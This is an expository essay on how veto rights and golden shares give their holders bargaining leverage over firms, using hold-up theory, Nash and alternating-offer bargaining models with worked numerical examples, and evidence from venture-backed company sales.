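# How a right to block a firm's decisions becomes leverage over its conduct

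## Veto rights, special shares and the hold-up problem

A veto right over a company lets its holder block certain decisions, but not propose or order them. Investors, lenders and governments hold such rights in many companies. Suppose a battery maker wants to issue new shares to pay for a second factory. Its articles of association, which serve as its constitution, forbid any new issue without the government's written consent. The government kept this power to prevent a foreign takeover. The new investors are all domestic, and the minister has no objection to them. But the company is also about to close a loss-making plant in another town, and the minister lets the directors know that consent would come more easily if the plant stayed open. If the second factory is worth more to the company than the closure would save, the directors will probably keep the plant open.

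The minister had no power to order that, but the company needed the minister's signature and gave something the veto does not cover in return. The holder is the party that owns a veto right, here the government. A trigger is a decision on the list that needs the holder's consent, here the share issue. A concession is anything the company gives for consent, in money or in conduct. A party's fallback is what it has if the holder refuses. For the battery maker, that might be a smaller factory and a bank loan.

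### How a veto differs from other kinds of control

An owner's powers over an asset are open-ended, unlike a veto holder's, which are limited to those specifically granted. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, define ownership as holding the residual rights of control over an asset, meaning every right to decide about it that the owner has not signed away and nobody has taken by force. An owner can still be subject to someone else's veto, as in their example of a firm that owns a machine but may not sell it without permission from the lenders who took it as collateral.

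An outsider with a board seat can vote on whatever comes before the directors, but the other directors can outvote them. A veto can't be outvoted, and *When Should Control Be Shared?*, a paper in Management Science, uses this difference to explain why outsiders so often bargain for vetoes instead of seats. A lender can use a loan contract to require its approval before the firm sells assets or raises its dividend. A union can negotiate the same right over new technology or job cuts. The veto securely protects each of them where its interests conflict with management's, and leaves management free to decide other matters.

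A regulator's power to approve a merger looks more like a veto, and may have the same effect on a single deal. But a regulator usually applies public rules to a whole sector, while a veto right attaches to one company and its holder may have no published standard to apply. *One share, one vote?* (2005), an article by the economics consultancy Oxera, quotes the European Commission's argument that regulation interferes to a predictable degree and for agreed public purposes, whereas special rights leave investors guessing about what the government intends. The Commission was not a neutral observer, since it was fighting such rights in court at the time, but its point about investors' uncertainty is fair.

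### The special share

The best-known state veto is the special share, or golden share, often a single share held by a state, which carries veto or other rights out of proportion to its economic value. According to the European Corporate Governance Institute's briefing *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism*, these shares became prominent in the 1980s, when Margaret Thatcher's government sold British state companies to private investors and often kept one share with extraordinary powers.

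Early special shares had a modest purpose, which was to protect newly privatised firms from takeover while they adjusted to private ownership. Amersham International left state ownership in February 1982 with such a share. Six years later the energy secretary gave it up, telling Parliament that the company no longer needed the protection, according to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament. Jaguar's share, created in August 1984, let the trade secretary veto any change to a rule that no investor could hold more than 15 percent of the company. It was due to lapse at the end of 1990, when the carmaker was expected to have come through its "formative years" (Hansard, 1986).

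By November 1996 the government held special shares in nineteen companies, among them BT, British Gas and the airports operator BAA. Each share had a nominal value of £1, which Hansard (1996) describes as "a minute proportion" of the company's share capital. A few days later, a minister set out the usual powers in another written answer in Hansard (1996). One clause barred any person, or group acting together, from holding more than 15 percent of a company. Shareholders could not vote to change this cap without the government's written consent. In companies with defence or security work, the powers might also cover the nationality of directors, the sale of important assets and the total level of foreign ownership. The special shares gave the government no vote at general meetings and no say in day-to-day business.

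The articles of association of Rolls-Royce (2022) set out the terms of one such share. Only the Crown may hold it. The board needs the holder's written consent before it winds the company up voluntarily, or disposes of the whole or a material part of either the group or its nuclear business, which makes propulsion units for submarines. A part is material if it accounts for at least 25 percent of net assets or of average profits. The holder may attend general meetings and speak, but not vote. If the company goes into liquidation, the holder gets its £1 back before anyone else is paid, and nothing more.

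Some veto rights also cover a company's financing. Cable & Wireless' *Privatisation History* records that from 1983 to 2002 the telecommunications company needed the government's consent to issue any shares whose voting rights differed from those of its ordinary shares. Such a company can still raise money without consent, but only in forms the veto does not cover.

A special share's power does not depend on its £1 nominal value. Ordinary shares carry votes and dividends in proportion to their number, but the powers of a special share come from the wording of the articles, and as Oxera notes, a government can have those powers without owning any shares. The value of the holder's consent depends on the transaction that requires it. If a merger would add £500 million to a company's value, the company would rather give up much of that sum than lose the merger. The company also cannot remove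 the veto by paying the holder £1, since at Rolls-Royce, for example, the right to call for redemption belongs to the holder.

Special £1 shares in Britain's water and electricity companies had kept any one investor from controlling more than 15 percent of the votes. The government redeemed them in 1995, and within two years, Oxera reports, eleven of the twelve regional electricity companies had merged or passed to new owners, most of them foreign. The timing suggests that the shares had deterred bidders, though it does not prove that they alone had done so.

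Other European governments copied the device, and a 2004 survey found special rights in 141 companies in the European Union, even after court rulings had pushed several states to give theirs up. Governments seem to have treated these rights as a substitute for owning large stakes. Bortolotti and Faccio (2008), in *Government Control of Privatized Firms*, found that governments in OECD countries still controlled 62.4 percent of privatised firms at the end of 2000. They tended to do so through large shareholdings in civil-law countries and through golden shares in common-law countries. Legal tradition made no difference to how much control governments kept once both methods were counted. Interest in golden shares has revived since 2025, when the United States government took one in U.S. Steel.

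### Hold-up

A veto right gives its holder little leverage over a company that can drop the blocked plan and do something equally good. The leverage grows as the company commits itself to the plan. Economists explained why in the 1970s, while studying why firms sometimes own their suppliers instead of buying from them.

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) uses the example of a printing press installed to serve one publisher, who agrees to pay the owner $5,500 a day. The press costs $4,000 a day to finance and $1,500 to run, so the owner just breaks even. Before buying the press, the owner would have refused any lower offer. Afterwards, most of the financing cost can't be recovered, and the owner's best alternative is a second publisher who would pay $3,500 a day to use the press where it stands. The first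 publisher can therefore cut the rent to just over $3,500 and keep using the press, which puts up to $2,000 a day of the owner's income at risk. Without the second publisher, the owner could only move the press elsewhere, where it would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day after running costs, and the amount at risk would rise to $3,000.

This is hold-up, which means taking part of another party's gain by withholding cooperation it needs once it has committed itself. Klein and colleagues credit the term to the economist Victor Goldberg, who had used it in writing about regulation. The press owner can also hold up the newspaper. A newspaper with no other press at hand loses heavily if it misses an edition, so the owner can demand more than $5,500. A clear contract is only a partial defence because the newspaper would suffer the loss before a court ruled.

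The battery maker is in a similar position if it has already bought land and ordered machines for the second factory. If the minister had named the condition before the company spent that money, the directors could have factored in the cost of the old plant and perhaps chosen another project. Now they weigh the cost of meeting the condition against what they would lose on everything they cannot resell.

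Williamson (1979), in *Transaction-Cost Economics*, describes how a buyer that may start with many possible suppliers comes to depend on one. Once a supplier has built specialised equipment, the two depend on each other, and competition gives way to bilateral monopoly. Their contract cannot foresee everything, so they will have to adapt it, and whenever one side proposes a change, the other can bargain over the gain. Some useful changes are never proposed because the side that would propose them expects to lose the benefit in haggling. A list of decisions that trigger a veto largely identifies these occasions for bargaining in advance. The list also tends to cover large decisions, such as mergers and disposals, and Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, says that partners are apt to abandon cooperation when the stakes are high.

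Grossman and Hart argue that a right to refuse need not stop good projects. In their version of the printing story, a contract covers one print run and the book sells well enough to justify another. The contract doesn't provide for a second run, so the owner of the press decides. If both sides know the same facts and can renegotiate at no cost, they will agree on the second run, because there is a gain to share. But a printer who owns the press can refuse, and so gets more of that gain. People who foresee this invest differently beforehand.

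Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, illustrate that last effect with a numerical example. A yacht's chef can spend 100 on learning a cuisine that would be worth 240 to the only available customer. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef needs only the customer's agreement, expects half of the 240, which is 120, and learns the cuisine. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs the agreement of both, expects a third, which is 80, and does not learn it. Hart and Moore generalize this reasoning and conclude that no more than one party should have veto power over an asset. They add that the result may fail where people invest in physical assets rather than in their own skills, which is a large exception for a company that builds factories.

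Real cases are hard to spot because the disputed project usually goes ahead after a successful hold-up. Klein (2009) describes the most famous case in *Asset specificity and holdups*. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy its closed car bodies only from Fisher Body for ten years, at a cost-plus price. In 1922 it asked Fisher to build new plants next to General Motors' assembly lines. Fisher resisted until General Motors took on half of the extra capital cost, with the generous price formula unchanged. General Motors owned 60 percent of Fisher Body at the time, but its majority did not help because it had placed those shares in a voting trust over which Fisher had a veto.

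Fisher built every plant in those years where General Motors wanted it, so no investment was blocked. Klein therefore distinguishes Fisher's threat, which was to refuse to build, from how it carried out the hold-up, which was by getting a better contract in return for building. He also insists that a hold-up requires no deceit, whereas Williamson usually defines opportunism as involving guile. Economists still dispute the facts of the case. Ronald Coase objected more broadly that firms seldom behave this way, because they need future business and can write safeguards into their contracts. Klein replies that safeguards and reputation usually work, and that hold-ups happen when an unforeseen event makes the potential gain too large for them to deter. That seems right, but it makes hold-up an occasional hazard rather than the normal condition of business.

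*When Should Control Be Shared?* presents vetoes as even less of a threat. It grants that a veto holder might "extort concessions", but argues that managers have more options than outsiders do and that the law penalises bad faith. This view rests partly on the paper's own model, in which management makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and so has all the bargaining power. The paper's evidence on lending is less reassuring. It cites a 1993 study by Beneish and Press of firms that had broken an accounting covenant, a promise to the lender about the firm's finances. Most of them got a waiver but paid substantially higher interest and fees in return.

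### Related and unrelated concessions

It is not obvious that those lenders were holding anyone up. A firm that breaks a covenant has often become a riskier borrower, and a higher rate may just compensate the lender for the added risk. Compensation for a real harm differs from a payment that a veto holder can extract only because the firm needs its consent.

Concessions in conduct call for a similar distinction between related ones, which serve the purpose for which the holder received its veto, and unrelated ones. A promise by the battery maker's new investors not to sell their shares abroad is related, since the government kept its veto to prevent a foreign takeover. Keeping the loss-making plant open looks unrelated, but the minister could answer, perhaps sincerely, that the plant is part of the country's capacity to make batteries, and that nobody would care about foreign buyers if that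 capacity did not matter.

The documents seldom settle such an argument. The Rolls-Royce articles specify to the percentage point which disposals need consent, but not the grounds on which the holder may refuse it. On a lesser matter, judging whether a change to the company's definitions harms its rights, the holder must act reasonably and in good faith. Ministers have preferred to leave the grounds for refusal open. Sir George Young told Parliament that it was "not possible to define in advance" when the government would use its special shares, according to Hansard (1995). The choice of holder adds to the difficulty, because a minister responsible for a whole industry wants many things from its companies and can connect most of them to the purpose of a veto with a little effort. Hansard (1985) shows the energy secretary exercising the rights in Enterprise Oil, and the trade and industry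 secretary those in British Telecommunications and British Aerospace.

The amount demanded can also make the distinction unclear. If a share issue would cost the holder £10 million and it asks for £50 million, £40 million of the price has nothing to do with harm, but outsiders rarely know what the issue would cost the holder. The battery maker's case is one of leverage because the minister had no objection to the share issue, but only the minister knows that for certain.

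A state could hold a share in a company that develops frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) that lets it veto decisions such as mergers, financings and relocations. Could the state trade its consent for access to the models, favoured deployments or political compliance?

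## What sets the price of consent

The price of consent depends mainly on what each side would have if the holder of the right refused. Economists usually calculate it with a rule for dividing a gain that two people can obtain only by cooperating. Nash derived the rule in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) from a few conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet.

Nash assumed that both people are rational, bargain equally well and know each other's preferences. They should not settle for one deal if another would be better for both. If their positions are mirror images, they should gain equally. If they would choose a deal from a long list, they should also choose it from any shorter list that includes it. Nash proved that only one rule meets these conditions. The two should pick the deal that maximizes the product of their gains, measuring each gain from what that person would get without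 an agreement.

Suppose a firm has a project worth $10 billion to it, and would earn $4 billion from its fallback if the holder refused. The holder doesn't care whether the project goes ahead. If the firm makes a concession worth $2 billion, it gains $4 billion and the holder gains $2 billion, so the product of their gains is 8. A $4 billion concession swaps the two gains, and the product is again 8. The product is highest, at 9, when the concession is $3 billion and each side gains $3 billion. When both sides care only about money, Nash's rule always gives them equal gains.

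### Deriving the price

Few holders are that indifferent, so the general case needs more variables. Let V be the project's value to the firm and B the value of the firm's fallback. The project may harm the holder by an amount h. Blocking it may also leave the holder worse off by an amount k, as when a government loses the taxes it would have collected from a new factory. The bargaining share, β, is the fraction of the joint gain that goes to the holder. Nash's assumption of equal skill makes it one half, but it can be anything from zero to one.

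Call the concession t. If the two sides agree, the firm ends up with V − t and the holder with t − h. If the holder refuses, the firm has B and the holder has −k. The firm therefore gains V − t − B from an agreement, and the holder gains t − h + k. Adding the two gains cancels t, because the holder receives what the firm gives up. The joint gain is

V − B − h + k

If this is negative, no concession can leave both sides better off, and the holder will block the project. With V at 10, B at 4 and k at 1, that happens once the harm exceeds 7. Otherwise the holder gets its share of the joint gain:

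t − h + k = β(V − B − h + k)

Solving for t gives the price of consent:

t = β(V − B) + (1 − β)(h − k)

The term β(V − B) is the hold-up part. It depends on how badly the firm needs consent, and the firm pays it even if the project does the holder no harm. The term (1 − β)(h − k) is compensation, which rises with the harm and falls with what the holder would lose by refusing.

In the example above, V is 10, B is 4, β is one half, and h and k are both zero. The price is $3 billion, all of it hold-up. If the firm's fallback were worth $9 billion, the price would drop to $0.5 billion, with the same project and the same veto. A firm raises the price when it commits itself. If the battery maker buys land and orders machines, and this cuts its fallback from $9 billion to $4 billion, the price of the minister's signature rises sixfold.

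Now suppose the project does the holder $2 billion of harm, blocking it would cost the holder $1 billion, and B is back at 4. The hold-up term is still 3 and the compensation term is 0.5, so the price is $3.5 billion. The $2 billion of harm adds so little for two reasons. Refusing would also leave the holder $1 billion worse off, so it needs only $1 billion to be as well off consenting. The harm also reduces the joint gain, and the two sides share that loss. The holder gets the $1 billion it would have accepted plus $2.5 billion, which is half of the $5 billion joint gain.

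Every extra billion of harm raises this price by half a billion, if the firm believes the harm is real. The holder therefore has a reason to exaggerate the harm and play down what it would lose by refusing, while the firm has a reason to overstate its fallback. The formula also assumes that a concession is worth as much to the holder as the firm loses by making it, which is true of cash but often not of changes in conduct.

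The fallback, B, could mean either what a party receives while talks continue or what it could get by walking away for good. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), a survey of the theory, treats the two differently. Income during the talks belongs in the formula. What the party could get by leaving affects the price only if it is better than the deal the party would otherwise get, since nobody gains by leaving for something worse.

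Suppose the firm earns nothing while it waits for consent. The two sides then split the whole $10 billion equally, so the price of consent is $5 billion. If the firm could walk away with $4 billion, the price would still be $5 billion rather than $3 billion. If it could walk away with $9 billion, the price would fall to $1 billion, because the holder would have to leave the firm at least $9 billion. The battery maker's smaller factory is this kind of alternative, since building it means giving up the larger one. A mediocre fallback may therefore protect a firm less than the formula implies. Binmore and colleagues warn that small changes to the bargaining procedure can alter such results, and that another well-known model treats outside options very differently. The formula is useful for comparing cases, but not for predicting the actual price.

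### The power to propose

The price of consent depends as much on how the two sides split the joint gain from a deal as on the fallback, and the right to refuse does not by itself give the holder any particular share. In the standard model, the two sides take turns making offers, and both prefer to settle sooner. If the offers come in quick succession, the split depends on how patient each side is relative to the other. For example, a holder that discounts the future at 5 percent a year gets three quarters of the joint gain when the firm discounts it at 15 percent.

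The bargaining procedure can matter even more than patience. If the firm can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, β is zero. The firm then offers h − k, just enough to make consent no worse for the holder than refusal. In the example with harm, that is $1 billion. If the holder could make the final offer instead, it would demand everything the firm stands to gain, V − B, or $6 billion.

| Case (V = 10, in billions of dollars) | B | h | k | β | Concession |
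|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harm, equal bargaining | 4 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 3 |
| Better fallback | 9 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0.5 |
| Project harms the holder | 4 | 2 | 1 | ½ | 3.5 |
| Firm makes the final offer | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Holder makes the final offer | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The holder may get nothing for its consent. Suppose a project harms a government by $2 billion, but blocking it would cost the government $5 billion because the firm is a large employer and would shrink without it. Then h − k is −3. In principle the firm could ask the government to pay for the project, but it could hardly threaten to drop a project it wants anyway. So the firm offers nothing, and the government consents to a project that harms it. A bare veto protects its holder only against projects that would harm it more than refusing them would.

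Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modeled local budget referendums. An official proposes a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending reverts to a level the law sets in advance. The official, who wants to spend as much as possible and knows what the voters want, proposes the largest budget that a majority still prefers to the reversion level.

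Suppose the deciding voter wants to spend $5 million and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If rejection means a budget of $3 million, this voter will accept anything up to $7 million. If rejection means no budget, the official can ask for $10 million. Romer and Rosenthal apply the same logic to a highway department that proposes to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive a replacement the voters will approve, even though the old bridge's value should not affect the best size for the new one. If the old bridge is bad enough, the voters approve more than any of them wants to spend.

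Oddly, voters may therefore be better off if the official can levy some tax without asking them. A modest guaranteed budget makes rejection bearable, so the official can no longer threaten them with having nothing. Romer and Rosenthal proposed a test using school districts in Oregon but had not yet run it when they published. The sum each district could spend without a vote depended on its tax base in 1916, so districts with a small base should end up approving larger budgets.

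The official in these examples pays the voters nothing. A firm with the same power need not pay for consent either, since it can shape the merger or share issue until the holder barely prefers it to refusing. But the official also knows what the voters will accept and makes a single offer, two advantages that firms often lack.

*Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021) models a proposer who is unsure how much change the veto player wants. The possible decisions lie on a line from the status quo to the proposer's ideal. If the veto player is more likely to favour a small change than a large one, the proposer does best to offer every point on the line and let the veto player choose. The veto player then often gets exactly what it wants, even though the proposer sets the terms. If the veto player is more likely to favour a large change, the proposer may do better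 to offer only its own ideal and risk a refusal.

Single offers are also rare. A firm whose proposal fails will usually make a better one, and a veto holder who expects this has reason to refuse proposals it would otherwise accept. In *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022) find that this can eliminate the proposer's advantage. In that case, the proposer opens with a demanding offer and then concedes so quickly that the veto holder gets roughly what it wants, unless its wishes are extreme.

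Their main result, though, is that the proposer can sometimes avoid this by starting low. Suppose the status quo is at 0, the proposer's ideal is 1, and the veto player's ideal is either 0.4 or 0.6. The proposer first offers about 0.2. A veto player at 0.4 accepts, because it expects the next offer to be 1, which it likes less than the status quo. If the veto player refuses, the proposer learns that its ideal is 0.6. A veto player at 0.6 prefers 1 to no change, so the proposer can insist on 1 from then on. The proposer could instead offer 0.8, which either veto player would accept. Starting low is better if the proposer thinks the chance of facing a veto player at 0.6 is more than three in four.

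Both patterns of behaviour are consistent with rational play, and the paper suggests that norms may determine which one occurs. A holder's share may therefore depend on what the two sides expect of each other, which would not appear in the articles of association or the firm's accounts.

### When the holder cannot judge the proposal

A holder may also be unsure how much it will lose from the project. *When Should Control Be Shared?* studies this problem in a model with a manager, who proposes projects, and a stakeholder, who may hold a veto. Each project adds an amount π to both parties' payoffs, which is positive for a good project and negative for a bad one, and both parties know which it is. The project also moves an amount r from the stakeholder to the manager, so the manager gets π + r and the stakeholder gets π − r.

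The parties first agree whether the stakeholder will have a veto. The manager then finds a project and learns r. The stakeholder also learns r with probability z, and the manager knows whether it has. Next, the manager makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of a payment that is due only if the project goes ahead. The decision on the project comes last, and the stakeholder can still use its veto then.

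If the stakeholder knows r, the manager pays it exactly what it would lose, r − π, or nothing if it would gain. This is the price formula with β and k at zero, so hold-up cannot occur. The model's main contribution concerns the case where the stakeholder does not know r.

Under the paper's first proposition, a manager facing a stakeholder's veto never gets approval for a bad project. Such a project loses money overall, so the manager cannot compensate the stakeholder and still gain. The manager always gets approval for a good project if and only if the average value of r exceeds its lowest possible value by no more than the project's total gain, 2π.

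Suppose a good project adds 3 to each side, for a total gain of 6. If r is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, its average is 5 above its minimum, so the condition holds. The stakeholder expects to lose 2, so the manager offers 2, and every good project goes ahead.

Let r be anything from 0 to 16. The average is then 8 above the minimum, and the condition fails. A payment of 5 would cover the stakeholder's average loss, but the stakeholder knows that only managers with a lot to gain would offer that much, and that their projects take the most from it. It therefore holds out for 7. A manager with r below 4 gains too little to pay this, so a quarter of good projects fail. These projects would have hurt the stakeholder least, and some would have benefited it even without a payment.

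So a veto can block good projects even when its holder doesn't want to profit from it, and the risk grows as the effects of projects become harder to predict. The model implies that vetoes work best when their holders are well informed, and evidence from lending provides some support. *When Should Control Be Shared?* reviews research showing that private lenders investigate borrowers more closely than buyers of public bonds do, and write stricter covenants into their loans. Stricter covenants also tend to come with lower interest rates, which suggests that lenders pay for part of their veto in advance. When a borrower later breaks a covenant and pays for a waiver, it may be giving back some of the discount it received.

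The firms that paid for waivers in the study by Beneish and Press also had good reason to pay, because their fallback, in the formula's terms, was poor. Firms that failed to get a waiver fared worse, and typically had to refinance at much higher rates or sell assets to pay down their debt.

Distrust can also prevent deals when the proposer has many options. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) models a proposer who privately sees several workable policies and puts one forward. The responder can sometimes assess the proposal, but otherwise knows only that the proposer picked it. The main example has eight policies and a one in four chance that the responder can judge the proposal. The proposer puts forward a policy that benefits both sides 84 percent of the time, but a responder who cannot judge it accepts only about 17 percent of the time. Including responders who can judge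 it, 34 percent of proposals pass.

Both sides would do better if the proposer could commit to offering only policies that benefit both. The proposer's expected payoff would rise from 0.58 to 1.47, and the responder's from 0.10 to 0.53. Even picking a policy at random would be better for both than letting the proposer choose. The model has no side payments, and a concession might rescue some of these deals. But this remedy is limited because, as in the previous model, an offer to pay can itself be a sign that the project takes a lot from the holder. A refusal is thus weak evidence that a holder is trying to get a concession, since the holder may just not trust a proposal that it cannot evaluate.

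### Evidence from the sale of start-ups

The price formula is hard to test on governments, which seldom disclose what they asked for. Sales of start-ups are easier to study because the investors' contracts specify who should receive what, so any departure from them can be measured in dollars. Venture capitalists usually hold preferred stock, which entitles them to a set sum before founders and employees, who hold common stock, get anything. When a company sells for a low price, that sum can use up the whole price. The common holders then have little reason to support the sale, and they have some ways to obstruct it. Executives can refuse to cooperate, shareholders can vote against the sale or threaten to sue, and directors from the founding team can use their board seats, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2013), a site run by Columbia Law School.

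Broughman and Fried (2010), in *Renegotiation of Cash Flow Rights in the Sale of VC-Backed Firms*, studied how often venture capitalists give up part of their entitlement to get a sale through. They started with 193 venture-backed Silicon Valley companies acquired in 2003 or 2004 and found addresses for founders or executives of 141. Of these, 57 agreed to provide data, and 50 had complete records. The average sale price was $55 million. The investors kept their preferred stock in 42 of the 50 sales, and in 31 of those 42 their contracts entitled them to the entire price.

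In 11 of the 50 sales, common holders received money that the contracts had assigned to the investors. These payments averaged $3.7 million, or about 11 percent of the investors' entitlement, and ranged from $30,000 to $10 million. Across all 50 companies, investors gave up an average of 2.3 percent of their entitlement. No common holders gave up money to persuade reluctant investors to sell.

If these payments bought cooperation, they should have been larger where common holders had more power to obstruct. Broughman and Fried measured that power in two ways. In 21 companies, investors lacked a board majority and needed the vote of at least one director they had not appointed. Fifteen companies were incorporated in California, where the law requires a separate vote of the common holders and makes it easier for them to sue directors than Delaware law does. With other factors held constant,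 common holders received about $1.5 million more where investors lacked a board majority, and about $1.6 million more in companies incorporated in California.

The result for board seats is more convincing than the result for California law. Lacking a board majority also made a payment more likely, by about 27 percentage points, whereas California law had no statistically significant effect on that likelihood. Incorporation in California is almost uncorrelated with the size of payments until the regression adjusts for other features of the companies. The two states' laws also differed less in practice than on paper, because all but one of the Delaware companies held a separate vote of the common holders anyway.

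Interviews support the idea that investors paid to avoid obstruction. One entrepreneur said that investors who did not control the board had to pay to win over the other directors. At another company, the investors feared a lawsuit over the terms of the sale, so they made each common shareholder sign a waiver of liability before collecting a share of the payment.

Other results also fit the formula. Payments were larger, other things equal, where the contracts left common holders with nothing. Those holders had no payout to lose by blocking the sale, so their k was close to zero. But part of the money may have compensated them for a real harm, h, which is the loss of any chance that the company would later sell for more. The regressions control for this harm using the distance between the sale price and the price at which common holders would start to receive money, but that distance is a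 rough proxy.

The payments look small for the price of a veto. If the two sides bargained equally, and the common holders lost nothing whether or not the sale went ahead, an average payment of 11 percent would mean that the investors expected to secure 78 percent of their entitlement without the common holders' help. That seems plausible, because the common holders seldom had a veto that investors couldn't get around. Investors controlled the board in 29 of the 50 companies, which let them replace an uncooperative manager. They could also outvote common holders, for example by having the company issue or buy blocks of common stock that would vote for the sale. But the payments would be just as small if the common holders could bargain for only a small share of the gain from their consent, and the two explanations can't be distinguished with these data.

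The study may also understate what cooperation cost. Managers at 16 of the companies received bonuses when the sale closed, whether or not they stayed with the buyer. Managers often hold a lot of common stock, so some of these bonuses may in effect have been payments for consent, but the study does not count them. The sample includes only completed sales, so it omits any deal that collapsed because the sides could not agree on a price. It also covers only one region in the years after the dot-com crash, when many investors were losing money and had more cause to quarrel with founders.

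American bankruptcy law gives shareholders more power to delay a reorganisation than common holders usually have over a sale. Under their contracts, creditors should be paid in full before shareholders receive anything. Yet some studies that Broughman and Fried cited found that creditors gave up part of their claims in about 70 percent of cases, with an average departure from the contractual order of 7.6 percent. In countries where shareholders have no comparable power to delay a bankruptcy, payouts generally follow that order.

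## When the threat to block is believed

A holder can charge for its consent only if the firm thinks the holder might refuse, but refusing can hurt the holder more than the project would. Suppose a project is worth $10 billion to a firm whose fallback is worth $4 billion. The project does the government no harm, but blocking it would cost the government $1 billion in lost taxes. The minister demands $3 billion from the directors and threatens to block the project if they don't pay. If they refuse, the minister will presumably approve the project anyway to avoid losing the taxes. In the price formula, k is greater than h, so a single refusal is irrational and the threat looks empty.

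This reasoning assumes that the minister must give one final answer, but few holders of a blocking right have to. A holder can delay its answer, or not reply at all, while the firm runs short of time. It may also expect more requests and care what other firms will conclude from how it handles this one.

### Delay instead of refusal

If the $1 billion in taxes would have come in evenly over twenty years, a week's delay costs the government about $1 million. The firm may lose far more in that week if it has already bought the land and is paying interest on idle machines. So a minister who says the ministry is still studying the request gives up very little, and the directors can easily believe they will hear the same thing next week.

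The model of alternating offers in the previous section, in which each side can threaten only to wait, comes from a 1982 paper by the economist Ariel Rubinstein. *Bargaining and markets* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1990) gives detailed proofs for this kind of model.

Suppose the firm and the holder take turns to make one offer a week. Each week of delay costs the firm 3 percent of whatever it will eventually get, and costs the holder 1 percent. Let x be the holder's share of the joint gain when the holder makes the offer, and y the firm's share when the firm makes it. The holder has to leave the firm as much as the firm could get by refusing and making its own offer a week later. The firm has to do the same for the holder. So

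x = 1 − 0.97y

y = 1 − 0.99x

The solution gives the holder 75.6 percent if it makes the first offer and 74.8 percent if the firm does. The small advantage of going first disappears as the time between offers shrinks, and the holder's share becomes

β = r_F / (r_F + r_H)

where r_F and r_H are the rates at which the firm and the holder lose from delay. Here that is 3/(3 + 1), or 75 percent.

With β at 75 percent, the minister's consent costs $4.25 billion under the price formula, if the firm has its $4 billion and the government bears its $1 billion loss while the talks go on. A threat of final refusal would have been worth nothing. The two sides settle at the first offer because both can see what waiting would bring, so an outsider would see a quick agreement and no sign of obstruction.

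Only the ratio of the two rates matters. If the firm cuts its losses from 3 percent a week to 1 percent, the holder's share falls to half. A government with many other concerns may lose little from a slow decision, though a minister who faces an election in the town that wants the factory could be more impatient than the firm.

The wording of a veto often makes it easy for the holder to delay. The Rolls-Royce board, for example, needs the Crown's written consent before it sells a material part of the group, so the Crown can stop a sale by not replying. Under such a rule, the holder never has to announce a refusal or give reasons that someone might challenge. It can also change its mind without embarrassment.

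Deadlines are more complicated. A bank's promise to lend may expire, a merger partner may become free to leave, or the firm may run out of cash. As the date approaches, another week of delay threatens the whole project, and the firm's rate of loss rises sharply. But if the project's collapse would also hurt the holder, the deadline brings back the single final choice that made the minister's threat empty. Whichever side receives the last offer before time runs out should then accept almost anything, so a holder does best to raise its demands late, when the firm has no time to reply. *Voting and Vetoing* (Winter, 1994) studies a deadline on negotiations as a way to reduce the power of a committee member with a veto.

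A holder that expects more requests can also gain by refusing one at a loss. Suppose a project would do the holder $2 billion of harm and blocking it would cost the holder $5 billion, so a refusal leaves it $3 billion worse off. If the refusal convinced firms to pay $1 billion for consent every year from then on, and the holder valued each year's payment at 80 percent of the one before, those payments would be worth $4 billion today, more than the refusal lost. With only two more requests to come, they would be worth $1.44 billion, which is less than the loss. By this logic, a state with special shares in nineteen companies, as Britain had in 1996, could gain more from a reputation for toughness than an investor with special shares in only one. But the reputation won't sway a firm that would do better with its fallback than with a tough holder's terms, and it may put off people whose money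 the holder needs later.

### The firm's threat to walk away

The firm's threats must also be believable. The obvious threat is to stop seeking consent and take the fallback. This lowers the price of consent only if the fallback is worth more than what the firm would keep by staying, a result that goes back to Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton. If the firm expects to keep $5 billion by staying, the holder knows it will not leave for a fallback worth $4 billion.

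The early models treated the alternative as a fixed sum. In practice it is often another deal that the firm still has to negotiate, such as a bank loan. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* (Abreu and Manea, 2025) studies this case. In its model, a seller has one item and two possible buyers. In each round the seller picks a buyer, and either the seller or that buyer, chosen at random, names a price. If the other party accepts, the game ends. Otherwise, the seller can choose either buyer again.

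Suppose one buyer values the item at 10 and the other at 8. If nobody's behaviour depends on past rounds and everyone is patient, the seller almost certainly sells to the first buyer at a price close to 8. If the second buyer's value were 4, the seller and the first buyer would split the 10 equally at a price of 5, and the second buyer would not affect the price. Both results fit the finding of Binmore, Shaked and Sutton.

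But Abreu and Manea show that once behaviour can depend on what happened before, the price can be anything from 5 to 10, even though the second buyer would pay up to 8. It can fall towards 5 if everyone expects the seller to go back to whichever buyer has just refused a deal, because the buyers then hardly compete. It can rise towards 10 if a refusal by the first buyer would lead the seller into fruitless talks with the second, because the first buyer will pay more to avoid the delay.

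A firm that needs consent is in the seller's position, with the holder as the buyer from whom it can gain the most and the bank as the other buyer. A bank loan worth almost as much as the blocked share issue should protect the firm well, but much less so if the holder expects the directors to come back after every failed meeting. Abreu and Manea consider such patterns somewhat implausible, and show that two fairly mild restrictions rule them out. One stops a buyer's relative chance of a deal from jumping after failed talks with that buyer. The other stops the seller from approaching a buyer in the hope that the talks will fail. Abreu and Manea leave researchers to judge whether these restrictions suit a particular case. That seems wise, because directors who have spent a year on one plan may well keep going back to it.

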